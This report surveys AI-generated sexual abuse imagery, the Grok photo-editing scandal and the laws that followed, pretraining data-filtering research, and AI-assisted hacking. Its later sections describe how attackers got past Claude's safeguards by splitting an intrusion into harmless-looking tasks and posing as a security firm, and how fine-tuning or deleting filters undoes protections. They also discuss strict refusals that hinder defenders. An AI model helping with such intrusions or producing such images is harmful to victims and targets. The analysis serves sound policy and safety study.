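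Video grew much faster. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) counts 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Images and videos together came to 8,029, which IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) describes as a 14% increase on the previous year. Videos rose by more than the total did, so the number of still images must have fallen in 2025, by roughly a third if the IWF counted the same way in both years.

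The IWF found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). These totals depend partly on where analysts look and what people report, so they are a better guide to what circulates than to how much people make.

The counts also don't record which generators people used, so it's impossible to tell from them how much of the material comes from Stable Diffusion or whether filtering has reduced it. But the IWF says offenders often train models on pictures of real victims, which is easiest with open weights. It has also found subscription sites that offer ready-made models of particular children, so customers don't need to train their own.

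Children are also reporting more fakes of themselves. A British service that helps them get sexual images removed received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. The service counts pictures that children believe somebody has faked, so some may have been made with ordinary editing software.

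## Grok's edited photographs of real people and the law on sexual images

Making a sexual picture of a particular person with Stable Diffusion takes a suitable computer and some technical effort, or a model someone else has already made. In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X could get such a picture by typing a short request to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

### What Grok allowed

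X introduced Grok's photo-editing feature on 29 December, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users could alter photographs of real people, including by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis and posing them sexually. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) describes users flooding Grok's X account with such requests about women and children. Grok then posted the results publicly.

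DALL·E 2 for a time rejected uploads of realistic faces, but Grok's feature was designed to edit photographs of real people. An output filter could still have caught many of the resulting images. The filter would have mattered more than usual because Grok published the pictures as well as making them. A user of an ordinary image generator still has to decide to share the picture and find a website that accepts it.

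Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. Vergnolle argues that xAI removed its guardrails, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The size of the team is strong evidence that xAI neglected safety, but weaker evidence that it did so for those reasons.

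### How many pictures?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, randomly sampled 20,000 pictures that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised in an AI-assisted analysis. Grok made about 4.6 million pictures in that period, so CCDH estimated that roughly 3 million were sexualised, or 190 a minute.

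The New York Times separately estimated that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million pictures in nine days, and that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. This is close to CCDH's figure for women alone, which was almost two million over a slightly longer period. CCDH's total also included men and children. A gross error is unlikely when two organisations get such similar results, though both had to decide what counts as sexualised.

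The number of victims is unknown. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH did not assess whether people had consented to the edits. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves, and one woman may appear in hundreds of pictures.

CCDH also estimated that Grok made about 23,000 sexualised pictures of children. It extrapolated from only about 100 pictures, the 0.5% of the sample that likely showed children. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,500 to 27,500, before allowing for any mistakes in judging age. Vergnolle describes the figure as "at least" 23,000 child sexual abuse images, but it is a central estimate rather than a minimum, and not every sexualised picture of a child meets the legal definition of abuse material. Even the low end of the range is about four times the number of realistic AI-generated abuse images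 that the IWF counted in 2025, though the IWF includes only criminal images that its own analysts have found.

### Restrictions and investigations

X responded first with a warning to its users. Its safety account said in early January that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The threat might deter some users, but Grok would already have published the picture by the time X punished anyone.

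On 9 January, X restricted the feature to paying users. Fewer people could then misuse it, and those who did were easier to trace, but subscribers could still use it to undress strangers. On 14 January, X added technical restrictions on edits that undress people. The measures that month also included a ban on editing real people into revealing clothing, and blocks on the feature where it was illegal. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app could still undress people after the feature was restricted on X. Reuters later found that Grok still made sexualised pictures even when users said that the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

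Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, opened an investigation into X in January. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In October, Ofcom said it would now decide whether X had met its legal duties to protect people in Britain from illegal content. It had also found that users could see pornography on X without verifying their age, a problem X then corrected.

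As of early December 2026, the European Commission was still investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. According to Vergnolle, X has published three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it. If the Commission disagrees, platforms could leave a new generator out of their risk assessments by treating it as a separate product.

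Vergnolle also cites accusations in court cases that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material and left out "industry-standard guardrails", as well as a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. These are allegations, and the estimates of how many pictures Grok made are not evidence about its training data or Musk's intentions.

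### Why this harm belongs mainly to images

Even a single sexual deepfake harms an identifiable person because it uses that person's likeness, whereas a misleading political article may not harm anyone in particular.

These pictures can also do harm when everyone knows they are fake. Grok posted its edits under its own name, so people on X had little reason to think they were genuine photographs. The women in them still had to see themselves undressed in public, and to know that colleagues or relatives might see the pictures too. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a supporter of the EU's new ban describes the purpose of such pictures as "humiliating, degrading and objectifying" people, which doesn't require anyone to believe the pictures are real. So labelling a picture as AI-generated is a reasonable safeguard against political deception but a poor one against this kind of abuse.

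Text generators can be used for sexual humiliation, as image generators can. Somebody can use one to write a degrading sex scene about a named colleague and send it to the whole office. The story may be painful for the colleague even though every reader knows it is invented. A text model can also produce hundreds of threats, each worded differently.

Images still differ from text in two important ways. A fake photograph shows a real person's face and apparent body, whereas text that names the person leaves the reader to imagine them. Image generators also add much more to what people could already do. Anyone could write a crude sentence about a colleague before GPT-3, so text generators mainly increase the volume, but making a convincing fake nude used to take time and skill.

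Whether material reproduces a person's likeness may be a better boundary than its medium, because a voice can also identify someone. The EU's ban applies to sexual audio of an identifiable person as well as to pictures and video. It can cover a faked recording of a woman having sex, but it does not cover a written account of the same scene.

An audit of members of the European Parliament found that the harm fell mostly on women. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes or similar material for the names of all 720 members. They linked 50 members to such material, 46 of them women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. The count is based partly on search results whose content may never have existed, and on "gateway" pages that put a link to a nudification app, which makes fake nudes from ordinary photographs,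 beside a politician's biography or portrait. The researchers found sexualised fakes still online for eight members, all of them women. Their search would have missed any picture posted without the member's name.

### What the laws cover

The American TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether real or a realistic fake. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The act applies to "visual depictions", so it doesn't cover written material. It also doesn't cover offering the tool that made an image.

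In England and Wales, sharing a faked intimate image without consent has been a crime since January 2024, and creating one since February 2026. These offences also apply only to images. Shultz and colleagues report that Britain now has a 48-hour removal rule like the American one. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images from spreading.

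In Britain, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", a tool made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. The tool can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, which seems broad enough to cover a file of model weights. According to the government's factsheet on the Act (2026), making, possessing and sharing the images was already illegal, but the models that offenders train specially to produce them were not.

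The same act extends an existing ban on "paedophile manuals" to guidance on creating abuse images, so the ban covers written instructions but not sexual stories. The IWF found such guides on dark-web forums in 2023, including one on using existing abuse images to train a new model.

In August 2026, the official text of the British act still marked the sections on image generators and manuals as not in force, although the law firm Kingsley Napley had written in *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) that the act would take effect on 29 June.

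The EU's ban goes furthest towards restricting the generators themselves. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added it to the AI Act, and it has applied since 2 December 2026. The ban covers systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the conditions. A provider breaks the law if the system is intended to make such material. It also breaks the law if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

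| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main conduct covered | Written material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | In force, with removal duties since May 2026 | Publishing intimate images; failing to remove them | No |
| Intimate-image offences in England and Wales | In force | Creating or sharing images without consent | No |
| UK offence on abuse-image generators | Passed in April 2026; official text marked it not in force in August | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying the tools | No |
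| UK extension of the manuals offence | Passed in April 2026; official text marked it not in force in August | Possessing guidance on making abuse images | Yes, if it gives advice or guidance |
| EU ban in the AI Act | Applies since 2 December 2026 | Supplying or using AI systems to make sexual material without consent, or child abuse material | No |

The British and EU rules on tools would treat a product like Grok differently. The British factsheet says the generator offence will not criminalise AI developers, because it targets people who adapt models specifically to make abuse images. The EU's second condition, by contrast, can apply to a general-purpose product with weak safeguards. After January 2026, xAI could hardly argue that such misuse was unforeseeable.

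But the EU ban would not cover many of the pictures that caused the scandal. For adults, it covers realistic depictions of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. The regulation expressly excludes partially nude pictures that show neither, so editing a stranger into an ordinary bikini would often be outside the ban. CCDH's estimate of 3 million sexualised pictures therefore does not measure how many the new law would have prevented.

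It is also unclear how the ban will apply to open-weight models. The regulation lists data cleaning, refusal training, prompt and output controls and abuse detection among possible safeguards, and calls for corrective measures to take account of how the provider released the system. Fine-tuning a model on photographs of a victim is probably a significant technical modification, but deleting the few lines of code that run an output filter, as people did with Stable Diffusion, might not be. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models and the gateway sites that direct users to nudification apps.

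National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It also published draft guidelines, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported the next day that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. It is too soon to judge the ban after one day, but it will probably be harder to enforce against small offshore sites than against Apple's app store.

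### Permission to test for abuse images

Testers normally check whether a model refuses to make child abuse images by asking it for one. If the model complies, the tester has created an illegal image and may also possess it. *Government launches effort to stop deep-fake child sexual abuse images at source*, in Today's Family Lawyer, explains that this liability prevented developers from testing their models in Britain. For the same reason, Creţu and colleagues tested filters with pictures of children wearing glasses.

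Developers don't face the same obstacle when testing for most other misuse. OpenAI's researchers could ask Codex for ransomware and examine the code. A tester can check a nudification safeguard with an adult's photograph if that adult consents. A child can't consent, so testing the safeguard with a child's photograph requires legal authorization.

The new British legislation lets ministers authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF to test models, according to the government's announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The factsheet says ministers can also permit suitable organisations to possess the specially adapted generators, for example to learn what these can do. A company can't exempt itself by calling its own experiment safety research. The generator offence has separate defences for criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom's online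 safety work.

By contrast, the EU's ban on systems that make child abuse material has an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence, meaning the person had legal authority for the act. Under the regulation, this includes legitimate red teaming to check whether a system complies with the ban. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) likewise describes authorised testing as part of a limited defence under national law. A developer that tests in several member states would therefore need to check each country's law.

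These permissions matter more now that the EU requires providers to have adequate safeguards. Without the permissions, a company could be liable for a weak filter but unable to measure the filter's recall directly. An EU agreement reached in June 2026 to update criminal law on child abuse would also cover AI systems designed or adapted to make abuse material. It still needed formal adoption when INHOPE described it in December.

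### Free-expression objections

American digital-rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, object more to the 48-hour removal rule than to punishing people who publish deepfakes. A platform may not have time to check whether a complaint is genuine, and it faces penalties for leaving an illegal image up but not for removing a lawful one. It can protect itself by removing anything that somebody reports, including journalism and satire. President Trump gave critics an example in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the bill himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online.

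Supporters of a short deadline reply that intimate images spread quickly, and that a victim gains little from a correct decision weeks later. Shultz and colleagues criticise the EU for setting no fixed removal deadline. Both sides have a point. A short deadline should increase the share of abusive pictures that platforms remove, but also the number of lawful pictures that they remove by mistake. Penalties for knowingly false complaints and a quick way to appeal would reduce these mistakes without making victims wait.

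The EU's ban raises a different objection, because it restricts tools that also have lawful uses. The regulation states that the ban interferes with freedom of expression but is proportionate. The ban applies only to realistic depictions of identifiable people, allows material made with consent, and requires only "reasonable and adequate" safeguards from general-purpose providers. It excludes cartoonish nudes, as well as medical and clothes-fitting applications that either show no intimate parts or have the person's consent.

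A depiction counts as realistic if the woman's face and body are believable, even if the setting is absurd and viewers don't believe the scene happened. This standard fits the harm better than a test of deception would, but it gives satirists less protection because an obvious joke isn't enough to exempt an image. They can still draw a crude cartoon of a politician or write about the same subject. Extending the ban to writing would be harder to defend, since it could then reach memoirs and satirical novels about real people.

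Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs new rules when it hasn't fully enforced the existing ones against X. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess its risks. But that duty applies only to very large platforms, and Shultz and colleagues find that most sexual deepfakes are on small sites. Better enforcement against X would therefore not address much of the problem.

### OpenAI and erotic writing

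OpenAI has treated sexual text as a different problem from sexual images of real people. In February 2025, its published rules for model behaviour barred erotica in text, audio and pictures, except in suitable contexts such as science, news or creative work. That October, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive because of concerns about users' mental health, that it now had better tools to address those concerns, and that it wanted to "treat adult users like adults".

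OpenAI then postponed the change to early 2026 while it worked on estimating users' ages. In March 2026, it reportedly shelved the plan indefinitely because it wanted more research on the effects of sexual conversations and emotional attachment to chatbots. The planned mode was reportedly for written conversations, not pictures, voice or video.

The worries about erotic writing mostly concerned ChatGPT's users, who might be children or become too attached to the chatbot. An erotic story about invented adults depicts no real person whose consent OpenAI would need. Age checks are therefore a sensible safeguard for erotic text, if they work. They would have done little to protect the women whose photographs Grok altered, because an adult who passes the check can still edit a stranger's photograph to remove her clothes.

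## Deep Ignorance: removing dangerous knowledge from text training data

Removing pictures of children from an image model's training data did little to stop anyone willing to fine-tune the model. Filtering text has worked better at keeping language models from learning enough biology to help someone make a weapon. The main evidence is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained language models from scratch with and without the relevant biology in their data, then tried to teach it to the models that lacked it.

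### How the filter worked

The researchers tested knowledge of weapons indirectly, using WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on related subjects, such as how a virus becomes more infectious. Its creators had also collected 24,453 scientific papers on those subjects, which the researchers used as examples of what to remove.

The filter first checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary writing, such as "filoviruses". A language model had extracted the terms from 15,231 of the papers. Documents with fewer than two of them stayed in the training data without further checks. More than 90% of documents passed at this stage, which takes very little computation.

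A classifier could then check each flagged document and return the harmless ones to the dataset. The strictest version of the filter skipped this step and removed everything the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase that contained more science. A milder version used the classifier only in the final phase and removed 4.96% of documents there.

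Most of this text was probably harmless, because the researchers had set the classifier to remove a document on very slight suspicion. At a more ordinary setting, the two stages together removed only 0.94% of documents in the main phase. Even when both stages ran on the whole dataset, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

### What the models still knew

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The researchers tested what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone. In a separate test, they showed the model each answer by itself, without the alternatives, and measured the probability the model assigned to it. Guessing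 scores 25% on both tests.

| Training data | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with classifier in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models scored close to chance when they couldn't compare the possible answers. On multiple-choice questions, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, perhaps because the wording of the options hinted at the correct answer.

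Filtering hardly changed the model's general ability. The milder filter seems to have improved it, but almost all of the gain in the average score came from one test, in which the model guesses the last word of a passage. The tests mostly cover subjects other than virology, so the averages are poor evidence of how much less useful a filtered model would be to a virologist.

### Putting the knowledge back

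The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the WMDP papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens in all. Each step adjusts the weights using a small batch of text. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models protected by the best existing methods, which are applied after a model has been trained.

One of those methods, *circuit breaking*, trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful text. It worked about as well as filtering on unaltered models, but fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid it. The same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

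O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a lot. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good training material, and point out that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. But that sum included writing the questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the papers came from a public database, so collecting similar papers might be much cheaper. Truly dangerous material should be harder to find than these papers, though nobody has measured by how much.

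The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology by having Claude rewrite the papers with errors. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subjects.

### Supplying the facts in the prompt

Deep Ignorance tested whether the filtered models could use facts they had never learned, using 1,000 new questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary containing the answer. A model that can search the web could find such a passage without the user's help.

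Circuit breaking did prevent models from using the supplied passage, so it makes sense to combine it with filtering. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

This matters less if a search tool can find the information, because the person using the tool can find it too and the model may add little. But a model might still explain a difficult paper to someone who couldn't follow it, and a multiple-choice test doesn't measure that kind of help. The models in the study also handled only text, so the study doesn't cover biological instructions drawn as pictures.

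The same weakness could be useful to a developer that keeps its weights private. The developer could train one model without the dangerous biology and connect it to a database of the missing papers only when a vetted researcher logs in. Vetted researchers would then lose less from the filtering.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic published a similar experiment the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

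The researchers built six classifiers and compared them on test documents written by Claude. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions on what to flag, did best but was too expensive to run on a whole training set, so the researchers used a much smaller fine-tuned model that performed nearly as well. When they had Claude check the small model's choices as well, the filter stopped working, and a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the invented documents. A classifier's score on a tidy test set is evidently a poor predictor of how well it will filter real training data.

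Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because guessing gives 25%, and the model's margin above that fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Measured the same way, the milder *Deep Ignorance* filter cut the margin by half on multiple choice, though the questions and models differed. Anthropic found no significant loss in other subjects, including ordinary chemistry and biology. It did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the removed knowledge.

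### Follow-up and adoption in 2026

Both experiments removed whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual tokens instead. A model can learn from a stray sentence, as GPT-2 did when it picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents. Removing every document with such a sentence would discard a lot of harmless text.

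The models were too small to show dangerous skills, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With a filter that removed whole documents, the model did about as well as an unfiltered one trained with roughly 1/30 of the computation. Both kinds of filter worked better on larger models.

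That is encouraging, because Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters. But 1.8 billion parameters is still tiny by commercial standards. The fine-tuning results are also less favorable to document filtering, the *Deep Ignorance* method. Restoring the lost medical knowledge took 13 times as much text after token filtering as after a leading unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering.

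It is hard to tell how widely developers have adopted any of this. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several companies had mentioned filtering harmful text, but none had explained exactly what they removed or how well it worked. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reviewed 55 technical reports and found that developers were becoming less open about their filters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content from a language model's training text, with filters tailored to individual harms still planned.

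Developers of biological models have gone further, making filtering their preferred safeguard, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Evo 2 was trained on genomes, excluding those of viruses that infect people, animals and plants, and ESM3-open was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

### Whose writing a toxicity filter removes

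Developers have been filtering *toxic* text (roughly, text that is hateful, obscene, insulting or threatening) for much longer, but with worse results.

A popular early method deleted every web page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined what this had removed from C4, a widely used training set. Only about 31% of the removed pages were largely sexual, and others concerned medicine, law or politics. The researchers also used software to estimate each page's dialect. The list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation, including discussions of same-sex marriage, were especially likely to be removed.

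Classifiers avoid some of these mistakes but learn others from their training examples. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found that making models less toxic also made them worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minorities. The detoxification methods relied on datasets in which such language often appeared alongside real abuse, so they treated it as a sign of abuse.

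Filters still have this problem. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues ran four filters on sentences from the web in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026). Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual words caught 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. Automated systems flagged one sentence that only compared a drag queen in a story to the activist Sylvia Rivera.

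Two linguistics students judged a sample and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That is not a reliable false positive rate, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. But the pattern resembles the loss of women from DALL·E 2's training pictures, and several studies of text have now found it using different methods.

### Why some toxic text can help

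Toxicity filters also have a technical drawback. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models on differently filtered text and found that removing toxic text made the models less likely to produce it but worse at other tasks.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models on clean web pages and deliberately added varying amounts of toxic text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. When a tenth of the text came from 4chan, the average toxicity of the model's output rose from 41 to 50 on a scale of 0 to 100.

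The researchers then *steered* the models, adjusting their internal activity as they generated text. Weak steering reduced toxicity to 36 in the model trained on clean text and to 16 in the model trained partly on 4chan, with little loss of general ability. Strong steering brought the 4chan model's toxicity below 3 but made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The benefit shrank when 4chan made up more than a tenth of the training data.

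This is probably because a model trained on few examples of abuse doesn't form a distinct concept of it. Its representation of abuse overlaps with those of unrelated subjects, so suppressing abuse also disturbs them. With more examples, a model can separate abuse from other subjects more cleanly.

This helps a company that wants its chatbot to be polite. It doesn't help much against deliberate misuse of open weights, because a user can leave out the steering and get a more toxic model than before. Rewriting is a possible compromise. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) rephrases harmful passages to explain why they are harmful, and *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that models trained on rewritten text produce much less toxic output, with a slight loss of quality.

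### Facts that a model can lack and habits it can't

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filters can remove precise knowledge but not propensities, such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. They tested this on two models from the *Safety Pretraining* project. The model trained without toxic and harmful text resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it was much easier to mislead with a prompt full of examples of harmful answers.

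The difference makes sense because instructions for altering a virus depend on details that appear in a small number of documents, most of which use specialized vocabulary. A model can't infer those details from novels and recipes, and instructions with a wrong step may be useless. An insult doesn't have to be correct, so a model that has learned the names of groups of people and how people express contempt can combine the two, much as DALL·E 2 could combine a horse with ketchup.

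Rathi and Radford give a related explanation for why their filtered models were easy to train to refuse medical questions. Such a model only has to detect that the words are unfamiliar. This doesn't work for a model trained on text with abuse removed, because most of the same words also appear in the harmless sentences that remain.

How much usefulness a model loses through filtering also depends on how many people need the subject. Few users ask how to make a virus spread more easily, and a developer could make separate arrangements for those with a good reason. Medicine could be filtered out just as well, but hardly anyone would want a general chatbot without medical knowledge. Hacking is harder to judge because the same knowledge has both legitimate and harmful uses.

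Persuasion looks like the worst candidate for filtering, although none of these studies tried to remove it. A model can learn how to change people's minds from advertisements, sermons, charity appeals and newspaper columns. GPT-3 needed no rare facts to write messages about sanctions on China for Georgetown's researchers, and filtering out everything it learned that skill from would also leave it unable to draft ordinary text, such as a letter to a landlord.

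## Code agents that can hack: user checks and the Kimi K3.1 Pro data filter

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed hacking material from the later stages of training its model Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. This tested whether a filter can remove hacking skill, which depends on how much of that skill is specialist knowledge rather than ordinary programming. American developers had by then begun deciding which users to trust with their models' hacking skills. Neither precaution would have seemed urgent in 2021, when Codex gave criminals little help, or in 2022, when Brundage thought code generators less worrying than text or image generators.

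### From writing programs to breaking in

Codex suggested code, but a person had to run it and work out why it failed. A coding agent does both itself, which saves a programmer a lot of tedious work. The same ability lets an intruder's agent search a network, find that a stolen password works and continue without further instructions.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and had then threatened to publish it. Claude helped find vulnerable systems, collect passwords and decide how much money to demand. Gangs had run such schemes for years, but one person could now do work that used to need several.

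In November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group broke into a few of the targets. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. The group had split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude that they worked for a security firm. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work, so the group still had to check its results.

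OpenAI gave a calmer account in October 2025, saying that the attackers it had caught were using AI to speed up familiar methods and that its models had not given them new offensive abilities. The two companies' findings are compatible, because an attacker who can try many more targets in the same time is more dangerous even if the method is old.

### Official tests of hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

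The first, ExploitBench, measures how well a model can write an *exploit*, which is code that uses a flaw in a program to make the program do something its owner didn't intend. It contains 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches, from making the program crash to *arbitrary code execution*, where the attacker can run any commands on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Those models achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 didn't achieve it on any.

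For the second test, the institutes used a *cyber range*, a simulated network of about 20 machines built for practising attacks. A successful attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the two most reliable completed the attack six and seven times out of ten.

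NIST concludes that Kimi K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks once directed to do so and given initial access. The simulated network used in the test was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a way through that its designers had deliberately left. A model that fails to break into a bank could still threaten a small firm that doesn't monitor its network.

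Models have improved quickly. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, every model with public results scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, another test of long attacks. The best closed models began to solve some of its tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 later did too. Irregular attributes the remaining gap more to unreliability over long operations, including failure to recover from setbacks, than to a lack of basic security knowledge. If so, developers may improve a model's hacking just by making it a more dependable programmer.

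These scores measure what the models can do, which isn't the same as what a criminal can get from them. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

### One request, two purposes

A user might paste a mail server's source code into a chat window and ask the model to find a flaw and prove that an attacker could exploit it. The server's maintainers may need that proof to decide which of a hundred possible flaws to fix first, while a thief needs it to break in. Both may send the same request and receive the same exploit, so neither a prompt filter nor an output filter can distinguish a maintainer from a thief.

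The relevant difference is whether the user has permission, either because they own the system or because they were hired to test it. Anyone can claim permission in a prompt, as the spies did with Claude. A filter can still catch some requests that suggest a crime, such as one for a ransom note addressed to a named hospital. But testers hired to imitate criminals may make similar requests, and criminals can leave out the incriminating details.

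Strict filters therefore annoy defenders. OpenAI acknowledged in February 2026 that restrictions on security requests had caused friction for people working in good faith, and it cited a request to find vulnerabilities in one's own code as an example of an ambiguous request. Refusals may even hinder defenders more than they hinder attackers. A criminal can lie or switch to another model, but a bank's security team may be allowed to use only one product and can't pretend to be somebody else.

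Open-weight models give defenders another option. In July 2026, OpenAI models tried to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend them off. During an attack, defenders have to examine malicious code quickly and have little time to deal with a filter that refuses their requests.

### Checking the user

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework*, first published in 2023 and revised in April 2025, to help decide how strictly to protect a model. The framework sets capability thresholds for several kinds of severe harm. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to such harm. In cybersecurity, this means removing a bottleneck to large-scale attacks by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of important vulnerabilities.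 OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before it releases the model. The higher "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development.

In its 2022 hazard analysis of Codex, OpenAI rated the worst uses improbable because the model couldn't yet carry them out. The framework addresses this weakness by making a model's growing ability the reason to add protection. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model to reach "High" in cybersecurity, although it said it lacked definitive proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

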